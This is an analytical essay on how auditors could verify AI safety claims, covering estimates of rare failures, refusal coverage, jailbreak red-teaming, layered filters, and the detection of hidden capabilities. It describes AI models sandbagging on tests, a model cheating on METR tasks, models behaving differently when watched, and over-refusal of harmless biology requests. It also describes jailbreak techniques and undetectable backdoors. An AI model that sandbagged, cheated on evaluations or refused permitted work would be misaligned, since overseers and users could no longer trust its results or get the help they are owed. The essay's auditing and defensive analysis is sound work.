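Several research groups have tried to estimate failure rates without running millions of trials. One approach, importance sampling, is to make failures artificially common and then correct the estimate to account for this. If a changed procedure makes a particular failure 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure.

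Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on very small models with one to four layers. They chose outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs, and found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating to rare outputs did less well, but still better than plain sampling. However, the outputs were single tokens and the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, so the test was very different from a conversation about pathogens.

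Importance sampling also has to find at least one failure, or its estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that it still produces zero estimates for the rarest outputs, while an alternative based on internal activity tends to overestimate. They suggest that overestimates may be preferable when auditing catastrophic risks, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger.

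Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to ordinary harmful requests. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a safety-trained model fails when its failures are too rare to count directly. Safety training lowered the probability of some tokens and raised that of others. They reverse this change and continue past the original model until failures are common enough to count. From these failures, they calculate how fast the failure rate falls as they move back towards the trained model, and extrapolate to estimate the trained model's rate. They also reweight the same failures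 to get a second estimate. In one example, a model had to write code that compares secret passwords safely. Two thousand ordinary trials typically produced no failures, while 1,024 trials of a version altered this way produced 124.

In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate the researchers had measured directly. The method estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 from some 1,000 graded answers, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. But it requires both versions of the model and the full probabilities of every token. A developer has these, but an outside auditor of a closed model would need an agreement to get them. The method also estimates only how often a specified failure occurs, so it can't detect kinds of failure nobody thought to define.

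In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the variation between requests. They measure the probability that each request in a small test draws out the bad behaviour, even if it never does so in the test, and then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 draws out the behaviour with probability 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Their method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase, which gives 10^−2.67 for the worst in 10,000 and 10^−1.78, or about 1.7 percent, for the worst in 100,000.

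When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast behaviour across 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts for the single most dangerous request were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because this took much less computation than grading whole answers.

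A factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but it is a very wide margin for a signed opinion. The forecasts also assume that test requests come from the same distribution as the requests people will send, which fails if attackers adapt theirs to the model. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000. After a 1,000-request test, a company with 10 million conversations a day would pass that limit within hours. The zero-failure bound is weak, but it assumes only independent random trials. A forecast can reach much lower rates only by assuming that a pattern continues beyond the observed data.

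Neither method helps if the test cannot reveal the fault, and under AS 1105 an auditor cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type. Three million clean answers to crude requests in plain English would support an upper limit of about one failure in a million requests of that kind. Another 27 million would lower that limit tenfold, but the sample would still not include a request that somebody had reworded until the model complied, and it would not show how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

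## Can refusal coverage be audited?

Refusal coverage is the share of a class of harmful requests that an AI system refuses. Nobody can calculate that share, because nobody can list every request in the class. An auditor testing a company's sales can number the invoices and draw some at random, but no file lists the ways somebody might ask a chatbot for help with a weapon. People can use any language, hide the purpose of a request or spread it over twenty messages, and they think of new wordings when the old ones stop working. The auditor has to use a substitute: the requests people have actually sent, a benchmark, or experts' attempts to get past the safeguards.

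### Requests people have sent

Real traffic comes closest to an invoice file. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. With Anthropic's permission, an auditor could number those conversations and draw a random sample. If the sample contained no harmful answers, the zero-failure bound would give an upper limit on the share of all the conversations that contained one. The auditor would have to work quickly, because Anthropic deletes almost all of the data after the 30 days.

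This gives a rate per conversation, whereas refusal coverage is a rate per harmful request. To calculate coverage, somebody must first find the harmful requests, and the filter that blocks them identifies only the ones it catches. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful requests. The filter catches 900, and the model answers the other 100. The filter's log shows 900 harmful requests and 900 refusals, which implies 100 percent coverage, although the true figure is 90 percent. The missing 100 are among the 999,100 conversations that the filter passed, and a random sample of 3,000 of those would have only about a one in four chance of including any of them.

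Traffic also depends on the safeguards already in place, since people who expect a refusal may not ask. A sample of October's traffic can therefore support a conclusion about that month, but not about what a determined new user could obtain later.

### A benchmark built from a list of hazards

A benchmark replaces the missing population with a list someone wrote. The best-known example for refusals is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced it, sorts hazards into 12 categories. Four cover violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex crimes, and the sexual exploitation of children. The others are indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and suicide, hate, defamation, sexual content, privacy, intellectual property, and specialised advice on topics such as health or elections.

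The current safety version is 1.0. For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 that it keeps private for the official test, so that developers cannot train their systems on them. A group of models grades the answers. Four of the five grades compare the system with a reference:

| Grade | Share of answers that break the benchmark's rules |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |
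| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 percent |

The reference comes from the safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* If the reference broke the rules in 2 percent of its answers, a system graded Good could do so in 1 to 3 percent. A reader who wants to know how often a system fails needs the rate as well as the grade.

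AILuminate is useful to an auditor because its criteria come from outside the audited company and a wide group of participants developed them in an open process. That is roughly what ISAE 3000 requires before an auditor may presume that criteria are suitable. The auditor may conclude that the system had a certain failure rate on these prompts. But each prompt is a single message, so the test does not cover harm that develops over a long conversation. An overall rate can also fail to show where the failures are. Eleven bad answers in 12,000 would earn an overall grade of Excellent even if all eleven were about indiscriminate weapons, which is why MLCommons also grades each hazard separately.

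Most importantly, the ordinary prompts do not represent people trying to get past the safeguards. MLCommons has a second benchmark, still a draft, that adds such attempts, known as jailbreaks. None of the 39 models MLCommons tested did as well under attack as on the ordinary test. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does not name the models, so a customer cannot use its results to check a particular product.

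### Experts who look for failures

In red-teaming, skilled people attack a system to find its failures. They choose requests that look likely to succeed, much as an accountant picks out suspicious payments, so the PCAOB rule against projecting results from items chosen this way to the whole population (paragraph .27 of AS 1105) applies here too. If a red team sends 500 requests and gets five harmful answers, the 1 percent estimates only the team's own success rate.

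Those five answers do disprove the claim that the system always refuses. A red team that gets no harmful answers proves much less, and its result doesn't give a failure rate. Before Fable 5's launch, an outside bug bounty (a scheme that invites people to report faults) produced no "universal" jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The zero-failure bound can't be used to conclude that such discoveries come at most three times per 1,000 hours, because it requires independent random trials, and testers differ in skill and learn as they go. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window.

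"Universal" also needs a definition. In a 2025 document on its safeguards, Anthropic described the most worrying universal jailbreaks as those that work for the majority of questions in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A technique that worked on 60 percent of the requests would contradict a claim of "no universal jailbreak" under the first definition but not the second.

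Even a successful attack can lead to a dispute over what counts as a failure. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted access to it. According to the think tank CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the answers disclosed to it were either entirely benign or minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Both accounts may be accurate, since nobody had published a standard for deciding how serious a jailbreak is.

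Anthropic later published a page with two things an auditor could use. The first is a classification of cybersecurity requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. Fable 5 should block the first two categories and allow the last. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests and block "a large fraction", so neither allowing nor blocking any one of them would contradict the claim. The second is a draft severity scale from 0 to 4, which could serve as a measure of materiality. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find.

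This scale can give different results for identical behaviour. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same answer adds nothing and scores zero. Before the test, an auditor would have to fix the comparison date and the models and tools to compare with.

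### The exception that everyone copies

An average refusal rate does not account for attackers learning which requests work. Suppose a system refuses 999 of 1,000 different wordings of a request for the same dangerous recipe, so its coverage is 99.9 percent. Someone who tries the wordings in random order will need about 500 attempts on average to find the exception. If they post it online and half of all later requests for the recipe copy it, the system will refuse only about half of those requests, even though it has not changed and the test result is still correct for the original list.

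After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure is a useful measure of how well the company closed one known gap, but it doesn't measure what share of harmful requests the system refuses or how many similar gaps remain.

### A claim stated in effort

A better claim here is that assessors with a stated level of skill, time and access did not obtain a stated harmful output. An auditor can check who took part in the search, how long they worked and what they found, without needing a list of every possible request.

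The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for building such a claim:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who the attackers are and what the company assumes about them.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system and those that maintain the others over time.
3. Gather evidence, with outsiders either producing it or assessing the company's own.
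4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

The first step turns a rule for users into a requirement for the system. "Users are not allowed to use the model for cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from doing so". An auditor can test the requirement, while a company could satisfy the rule with a line in its terms of service.

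In the 2025 example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The company pays red-team members large sums for success, and they hold no shares in the company that might tempt them to fail. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Red-team members keep their accounts when the system would have banned them, but the company adds the delay a ban would have caused, which a separate team measures.

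The safety case then works out how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Let *r* be the number of harmful requests the attacker gets answered, *Q* the number they could get through per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the extra time they need to get past the safeguards for all *r*. If p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards after a given time, then

p_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_pre(*r*/*Q*)

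Suppose a project needs 150 answers and the attacker could get five a day without safeguards, so it would take 30 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days in total, the attacker needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. The company can then ask how many novices would persist that long.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and say that its parameters are highly uncertain and some of its assumptions are false, though a company can choose cautious parameter values. The model suits projects that take weeks or months. In their example simulation, risk passed the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a company that responded within one month would be in time. If a few answers were enough to cause great harm, a month would be much too slow. The example also covers only novices, while Anthropic says it is also concerned about well-resourced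 attackers.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every domain tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it took less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. It calls the resulting ranking of models "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many jailbreaks.

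These figures are more useful than a company's account of its own testing because they compare models under the same conditions. But they measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak for the first time, and copying a published one takes almost none. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release and look for jailbreaks that others have already shared.

### Refusing too much

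A system that refuses everything has perfect coverage, so any claim about coverage should come with the rate at which the system refuses harmless requests under the same settings. Otherwise a company could improve its result by making the filter stricter.

Anthropic made this trade-off openly with Fable 5. At launch, the safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 percent. By contrast, the filter added in response to the Amazon report increased the number of harmless coding and debugging requests that were flagged.

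Neither announcement gives a wrongful refusal rate. Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards intervened in less than 5 percent of sessions, but this is an average over all users, and a biologist would have triggered them constantly. The figure also doesn't show how many interventions were mistakes. If safeguards intervened in 50,000 of a million sessions and 500 of those sessions were harmful, 99 percent of the interventions would be wrongful. An auditor needs a list of harmless requests for each group of users likely to be wrongly refused, such as nurses, biology students and security staff. Anthropic may already have some wrongful refusal rates, since its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* mentions which of its filters have the lowest false positive rates.

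### When a weaker model answers

Fable 5 often does something between answering and refusing. When a filter stops a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the system by default passes it to a weaker Opus model, tells the user and labels the answer. Opus may then answer the request or block it too. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Through the API, the developer gets a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. The same request can therefore be refused on one channel and answered on another.

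Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests through the app. Fable 5 answers ten of them harmfully, and the filters pass the other 990 to Opus, which gives usable harmful answers to 20. Coverage is 99 percent if the auditor counts every switch to Opus as a refusal, but 97 percent if they grade the final answers. Only the second figure fits a definition that requires the system to redirect requests safely.

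Anthropic's published test is good evidence about its filters but weaker evidence about the app. The company showed that the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but it ran the test in a mode that blocked requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the flaws in the Amazon report.

Anthropic could reasonably reply that it meant to withhold abilities that only its strongest models have, and that an answer from Opus adds little to what people can get elsewhere. That is a different claim from refusing harmful requests, and testing it requires comparing the final answer with what other available tools can do.

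A hidden reduction in quality is harder still to classify. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on the model, which disclosed measures to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models. Users would not have known when these measures applied. Anthropic withdrew the covert policy the day after launch (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A grader who saw only a deliberately weakened answer would probably record it as an ordinary one. To detect the change, an auditor would have to compare the weakened answer with one from the same model without the limits. The scale from 0 to 1 in the example safety case uses the same kind of comparison.

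### Do layers of safeguards multiply?

Anthropic describes its approach as "defense in depth", meaning that no single safeguard is perfect but together they make misuse very difficult. If each of three layers misses 10 percent of harmful requests and their failures are independent, only 0.1 percent get past all three.

Failures are unlikely to be independent, because a request that looks innocent to one layer may look innocent to the next. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are well disguised. Each layer misses 46 percent of these and 6 percent of the rest, which still averages 10 percent. All three layers then miss

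0.1 × 0.46³ + 0.9 × 0.06³ ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 percent of requests, ten times the independent figure. The correlation between any two layers is only 0.16. If each layer instead misses 82 percent of the disguised requests and 2 percent of the rest, the average is again 10 percent but the correlation is 0.64.

| Correlation between layers | Requests that pass two layers, out of 10,000 | Requests that pass three layers, out of 10,000 |
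|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.16 | 244 | 99 |
| 0.64 | 676 | 551 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The third layer stops nine tenths of the requests that get past the first two if the layers are independent, but less than a fifth at a correlation of 0.64. An attacker who has learned to disguise requests succeeds even more often, getting 55 percent (0.82³) of the disguised ones past all three layers.

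An auditor can avoid assuming that the layers fail independently by testing each one on the harmful requests that earlier layers missed. In the 0.64 case, the second layer misses 10 percent of all harmful requests but 68 percent of those that got past the first, and the third misses 82 percent of those that got past both. Multiplying 0.10 by 0.676 and 0.816 gives the correct combined miss rate of 5.5 percent. The company therefore has to record each layer's decision separately and let the auditor run later layers on requests that earlier ones would have stopped.

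The design of the layers gives some idea of how much their failures will overlap. In the example safety case, the company uses the same newly discovered jailbreaks to retrain both the model and its filters, so a technique missing from that collection could get past both. Identity checks use different information, so a disguised request that gets past a filter will not necessarily get past them.

### A refusal claim an auditor could sign

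A claim that takes all this into account might read:

> Between 1 and 28 November, six testers who met skill standard S spent 1,200 paid hours trying to obtain any of the 40 harmful outputs on list K from version 4.1 of our model. They used the public app with the safeguards and fallback settings in annex A. Two experts applied rubric 2 to the final answers, whichever model wrote them, and found none of the 40 outputs. Under the same settings, the app refused 60 of the 5,000 harmless requests on list B and passed another 150 to a weaker model.

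Every part of this claim describes something that has already happened. The auditor can confirm the hours from server logs, interview the testers and have other experts regrade a sample of the answers. The auditor should settle list K and the rubric before the testers start, and check that the company has not left out an earlier team that succeeded. The auditor could also ask the testers to attack an older version with a known weakness. If they miss it, their failure to find a weakness in the new version is very little evidence that it has none.

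The company should also agree to publish any later success against list K. An auditor cannot assume that a success would become public, since most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone and lets them publish after agreeing on the timing, but it covers only cybersecurity. Someone who got help with a pathogen would have to report it another way.

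## Can an audit show that a hidden capability is absent?

Suppose a company claims that its model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. Its policy sets the danger threshold at 50 out of 100 test tasks, and in the auditor's test the model completes five. At least four situations could produce that score:

1. The model can't complete many more, whatever anyone does with it.
2. It could complete many more, but the test didn't draw the ability out, perhaps because the model had no way to run code.
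3. The developer concealed the ability, for instance by training the model to do badly on tests.
4. The model withholds the ability, because it responds differently when a task looks like a test.

The claim that a model lacks a capability is true only if the model can't do the tasks that require it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, whether the developer or the model is behind it. A developer can also hide a capability by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that shallow methods of removing a dangerous capability may only hide it. The developer could then report in good faith that the capability is gone.

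Accountants have a similar problem with unrecorded debts, which they look for in later payments. This works because suppliers want their money whether or not anyone recorded the bill. For a model, the nearest equivalent is what customers and researchers get it to do after release, which may reveal an ability the test missed. But most bills fall due within weeks, while nobody knows how long people will take to discover an ability, and they may discover a dangerous one too late. Before release, the auditor can alter the model's weights to see what changes, and examine the developer's training records.

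### Why a score is only a lower bound

If a model completes a task, it is able to complete it. If it fails, the auditor knows only that this attempt failed. Let *s*(*m*) be the model's score under method *m*, where a method is a particular combination of prompts, tools and further training. The model's ability is the highest score that any method could produce:

ability = max *s*(*m*), taken over all methods *m*

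Apart from luck, the auditor never observes a score above this maximum. Trying another method may raise the best score so far but cannot lower it. Elicitation means looking for better methods.

A recent test shows that a careful measurement can fall far below the maximum a system can reach. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists the 100 percent score under 17 November 2026 in its *Results* table.

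ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about the model's predecessor, explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7 percent in the standard setup to 99.9 percent in the adapted one.

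The run with the higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a small budget doesn't explain the lower score. More reasoning didn't always help either. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 percent with its reasoning effort set to "none" and only 17.5 percent at "low". An auditor therefore can't assume that the most expensive setting gives the best result, and has to try several.

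ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and 70.3 percent is a valid result for that purpose. But if OpenAI had claimed that Astra couldn't score above 75 percent, the standard test would have appeared to support a false claim.

OpenAI had good reason to look for a better setup. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is good news for a developer, so it may make less effort to find a better setup. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the benchmark's creator François Chollet accepts different settings for different companies "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". An audit report should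 meet at least that condition.

A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model achieved its successes without cheating. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model cheated on some tasks. When METR counted those attempts as failures, its estimate was about 11 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, and when it counted them as successes, more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

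Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, a financial auditor who can't examine some of the chosen items asks whether the conclusion would hold if all of them were wrong. For a claim that an AI system lacks an ability, the equivalent is to count every doubtful attempt as a success. A claim that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was below 50 hours would pass if the attempts in which it cheated were counted as failures, but not if they were counted as successes, as this rule requires.

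### How the bound moves after release

People can learn to get more out of a model without changing its weights. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the memory flaws of one common type. After a project called Naptime built better software around it, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it had several.

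Tools are probably the easiest thing to underestimate, because a model can use one general tool to build many others. In another ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code. It wrote a maze solver for one game, extended it to handle combat, and added a program that predicted how patrols would move. An auditor who tested the model without letting it run code would have learned little about what it could do with code execution.

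A test can also miss capabilities that a model gains from its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task may look safe, yet could learn the missing skills from material in the prompt. For example, a user might include a textbook that the test didn't provide.

Further training changes the weights. Customers can do this if the company sells training as a service, and anyone can do it if the company publishes the weights or somebody steals them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can restrict tools and training, so it can make a narrower claim than one that publishes the weights, as long as its own weights stay secret.

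### Models built to hide abilities

Researchers can test a search for hidden capabilities by hiding one in a model and checking whether the search finds it. An early example is *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). A password-locked model does badly on some kind of task unless the input contains a particular phrase. Researchers can enter that phrase to see what the model can do, then compare this with what the search found. An auditor of an ordinary model never has a correct answer to compare with.

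Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a contest with locked models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests, which covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking puzzles and noughts and crosses. Two of the models were sandbaggers, and each scored at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given its password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to provoke false accusations. A blue team of similar size acted as the auditors and had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

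In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the harmless models. In the final game, which was much harder, the team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could also train them. To win, it had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50 percent.

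| Model | What it really was | Suspicion before training | Suspicion after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

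The blue team therefore classified one model in five correctly without training and two in five with it. At the end of the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed. The percentages may be exaggerated because the rules rewarded extreme answers.

In each phase the team caught one of the two sandbaggers, a result compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models and a single blue team.

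Reading the models' answers was a poor way to find sandbaggers. A program that analysed Baobab's answers flagged its score of 49.9 percent as suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew was a copy, padded to seem larger, of a small model that the blue team already had as a trusted reference. The team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and mistook its ordinary failures for signs of sandbagging.

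Prompting did little better. Besides standard techniques such as giving worked examples, the team tried sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. Some harmless models improved more than Cedar did, often with prompts unrelated to the task.

The team also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and score it as honest or deceptive. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many tests, which made probes arguably the best method of the first phase. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's harmless habit of using double negatives and didn't help with Oak, so the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

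The most effective method was to train the model on one correct solution to the kind of task in the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had been holding back most. The team ran out of time before trying this on hacking puzzles, but a later analysis found that Oak would have gained about 35 points on them. Training on a different kind of task exposed Cedar's sandbagging but not Oak's, which was confined to one kind of task. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect.

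Some harmless models also improved after training on one solution. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, as did the trusted reference model on some of the reasoning tasks. Oak gained more from the training than from its password, which raised its score by only 13 points. The training seems to have taught the model something as well as revealing what it could already do.

These false alarms are a serious problem for an auditor who wants to accuse a company of hiding something. They matter less to one checking a claim that an ability is absent, because that auditor can report the higher score. Mukundan and colleagues make a similar point about AI regulation generally, that action can be justified without a single established explanation. The higher score is appropriate if users will be able to train the model, because what it can quickly learn is then part of the risk. Otherwise,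 the score may overstate the risk.

One correct solution may not work as well on every model. A password is an artificial reason for underperforming, and Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of some goal. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Someone also has to write the correct solution, which nobody could do for an attack that no human has yet thought of.

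### Altering the model to test it

Training a model on a correct solution is one way of tampering with it to see what it can do. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) studies a wider set of methods, which change a model's weights or its internal activity while it runs. The researchers used both tampering and ordinary prompts to attack models that had undergone safety training or "unlearning", which is meant to remove particular knowledge.

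For some kinds of tampering, the success rate correlated with that of prompt attacks the researchers had held back for comparison. Tampering tests are therefore useful even for a model whose users can send only text, because an auditor can't test it against a prompt attack that nobody has invented. If tampering succeeds easily, the auditor has some reason to expect that a prompt attack will eventually succeed too. This makes the altered model the best substitute so far for the accountant's later payments, though the evidence is a correlation across the methods the researchers tried, and a model that resists tampering may still have another kind of weakness.

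A hidden capability is harder to rule out when the developer is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant behaviour in a classifier that no feasible test will detect by querying the model. It also proves that, for certain learning methods that use random features, no feasible inspection of the weights and training data will detect the behaviour either. An auditor who suspects this kind of concealment has to investigate the people and the training process, because testing the finished model may never show whether the behaviour is there.

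### The argument that upper bounds are impossible

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a system's abilities but not upper bounds. Their main reason is that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best method of drawing those abilities out. Unlike an accountant, who can examine every item if necessary, testers cannot try every method.

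They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people. Here the auditor doesn't need the model's true maximum, only the highest score attackers could reach. If *A* is the set of methods open to attackers and *M* is the set the auditor has tried, and if *M* includes everything in *A*, then

max *s*(*m*) over *A* ≤ max *s*(*m*) over *M*

and the auditor's best score is an upper bound on what those attackers can do. To make *M* larger than *A*, a company can give the auditor a version of the model without safety training and let them train it further, while the public gets only a monitored service. The advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, and that evaluations at the time they wrote were very likely to miss important abilities.

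The exception doesn't apply to a model that acts on its own in harmful ways. It might use its abilities in ways no human tester discovered, so the auditor has no set *A* to cover.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what a developer has to assume when it infers from a failed test that a model is safe. The developer has to assume that it has considered every way the model could cause harm, and that its testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability. It also has to assume that the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, so that a model that fails the test can't do the dangerous task by another route. A forecast about the next model needs further assumptions, for example that milder warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability and leave enough time to react.

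They want developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and regulators to halt development if the justification is inadequate or the tests reveal unacceptable danger. An auditor can adopt the list without taking a position on halting development. A written assumption gives readers something to challenge, but a company could fill in the list as a formality. Mukundan and colleagues warn that completing a documentation checklist does not establish that the evidence supports the claim.

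The argument goes too far when it treats a failed search as hardly any evidence. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let β be the chance that the search would miss it. If the search finds nothing, and would not have found the ability by mistake, the probability that the model has it anyway is

πβ / (πβ + 1 − π)

With π at 10 percent and β at 30 percent, this is 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3 percent. If the model is certain to sandbag successfully, β is 100 percent and the probability stays at 10 percent. A failed search is therefore good evidence of absence only if the auditor can show that β is low. The auditing games suggest that nobody can yet estimate β reliably.

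### Arguments that the model could not have learned it

A company that makes an inability safety case argues that its model isn't capable enough to cause some harm. To support this, it can pick a task that is a necessary and fairly easy part of the harmful activity, have a strong team try to get the model to do it, and show that the best score is far too low. It doesn't need to find the model's exact limit. For example, if a model can't write a working ten-line program even with every available aid, few people would insist on testing whether it can take over a power grid.

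This reasoning still depends on Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions, especially the assumption that there is no other route to the harm. Outside reviewers challenged that assumption in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro by describing disasters that required no stealth. Inability arguments also become harder to make as models improve, and a developer whose model has reached the threshold has to rely on safeguards instead.

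A company can strengthen the case with evidence from training, which lowers π before anyone runs a test. Even a model that sandbags on tests can't change the records of how its developer trained it. For example, if larger models trained in a similar way on similar data lacked an ability even after determined elicitation, a smaller one probably lacks it too.

However, size alone is a poor guide to ability. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters (weights), about a thousandth the size of the two sandbaggers in the auditing games, scored 35.7 percent on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles. Size can also overstate ability, as it did for Yew, whose extra size added none. Barnett and Thiergart add that better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. The auditor would therefore need to compare the two models'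 training methods and data as well as their size, and the argument weakens quickly when a developer changes its methods.

The other argument for absence is that the relevant material was excluded from the training data. If the training texts contained nothing about how to make a certain pathogen, the model can't have memorised instructions for it. An auditor can't confirm this from the data filter's log, which lists only what the filter removed. If the auditor finds no dangerous documents in a random sample of 3,000 out of a billion, the full set could still contain nearly a million under the zero-failure bound. A program can search all billion documents, but it will miss any dangerous ones that its rules don't recognise.

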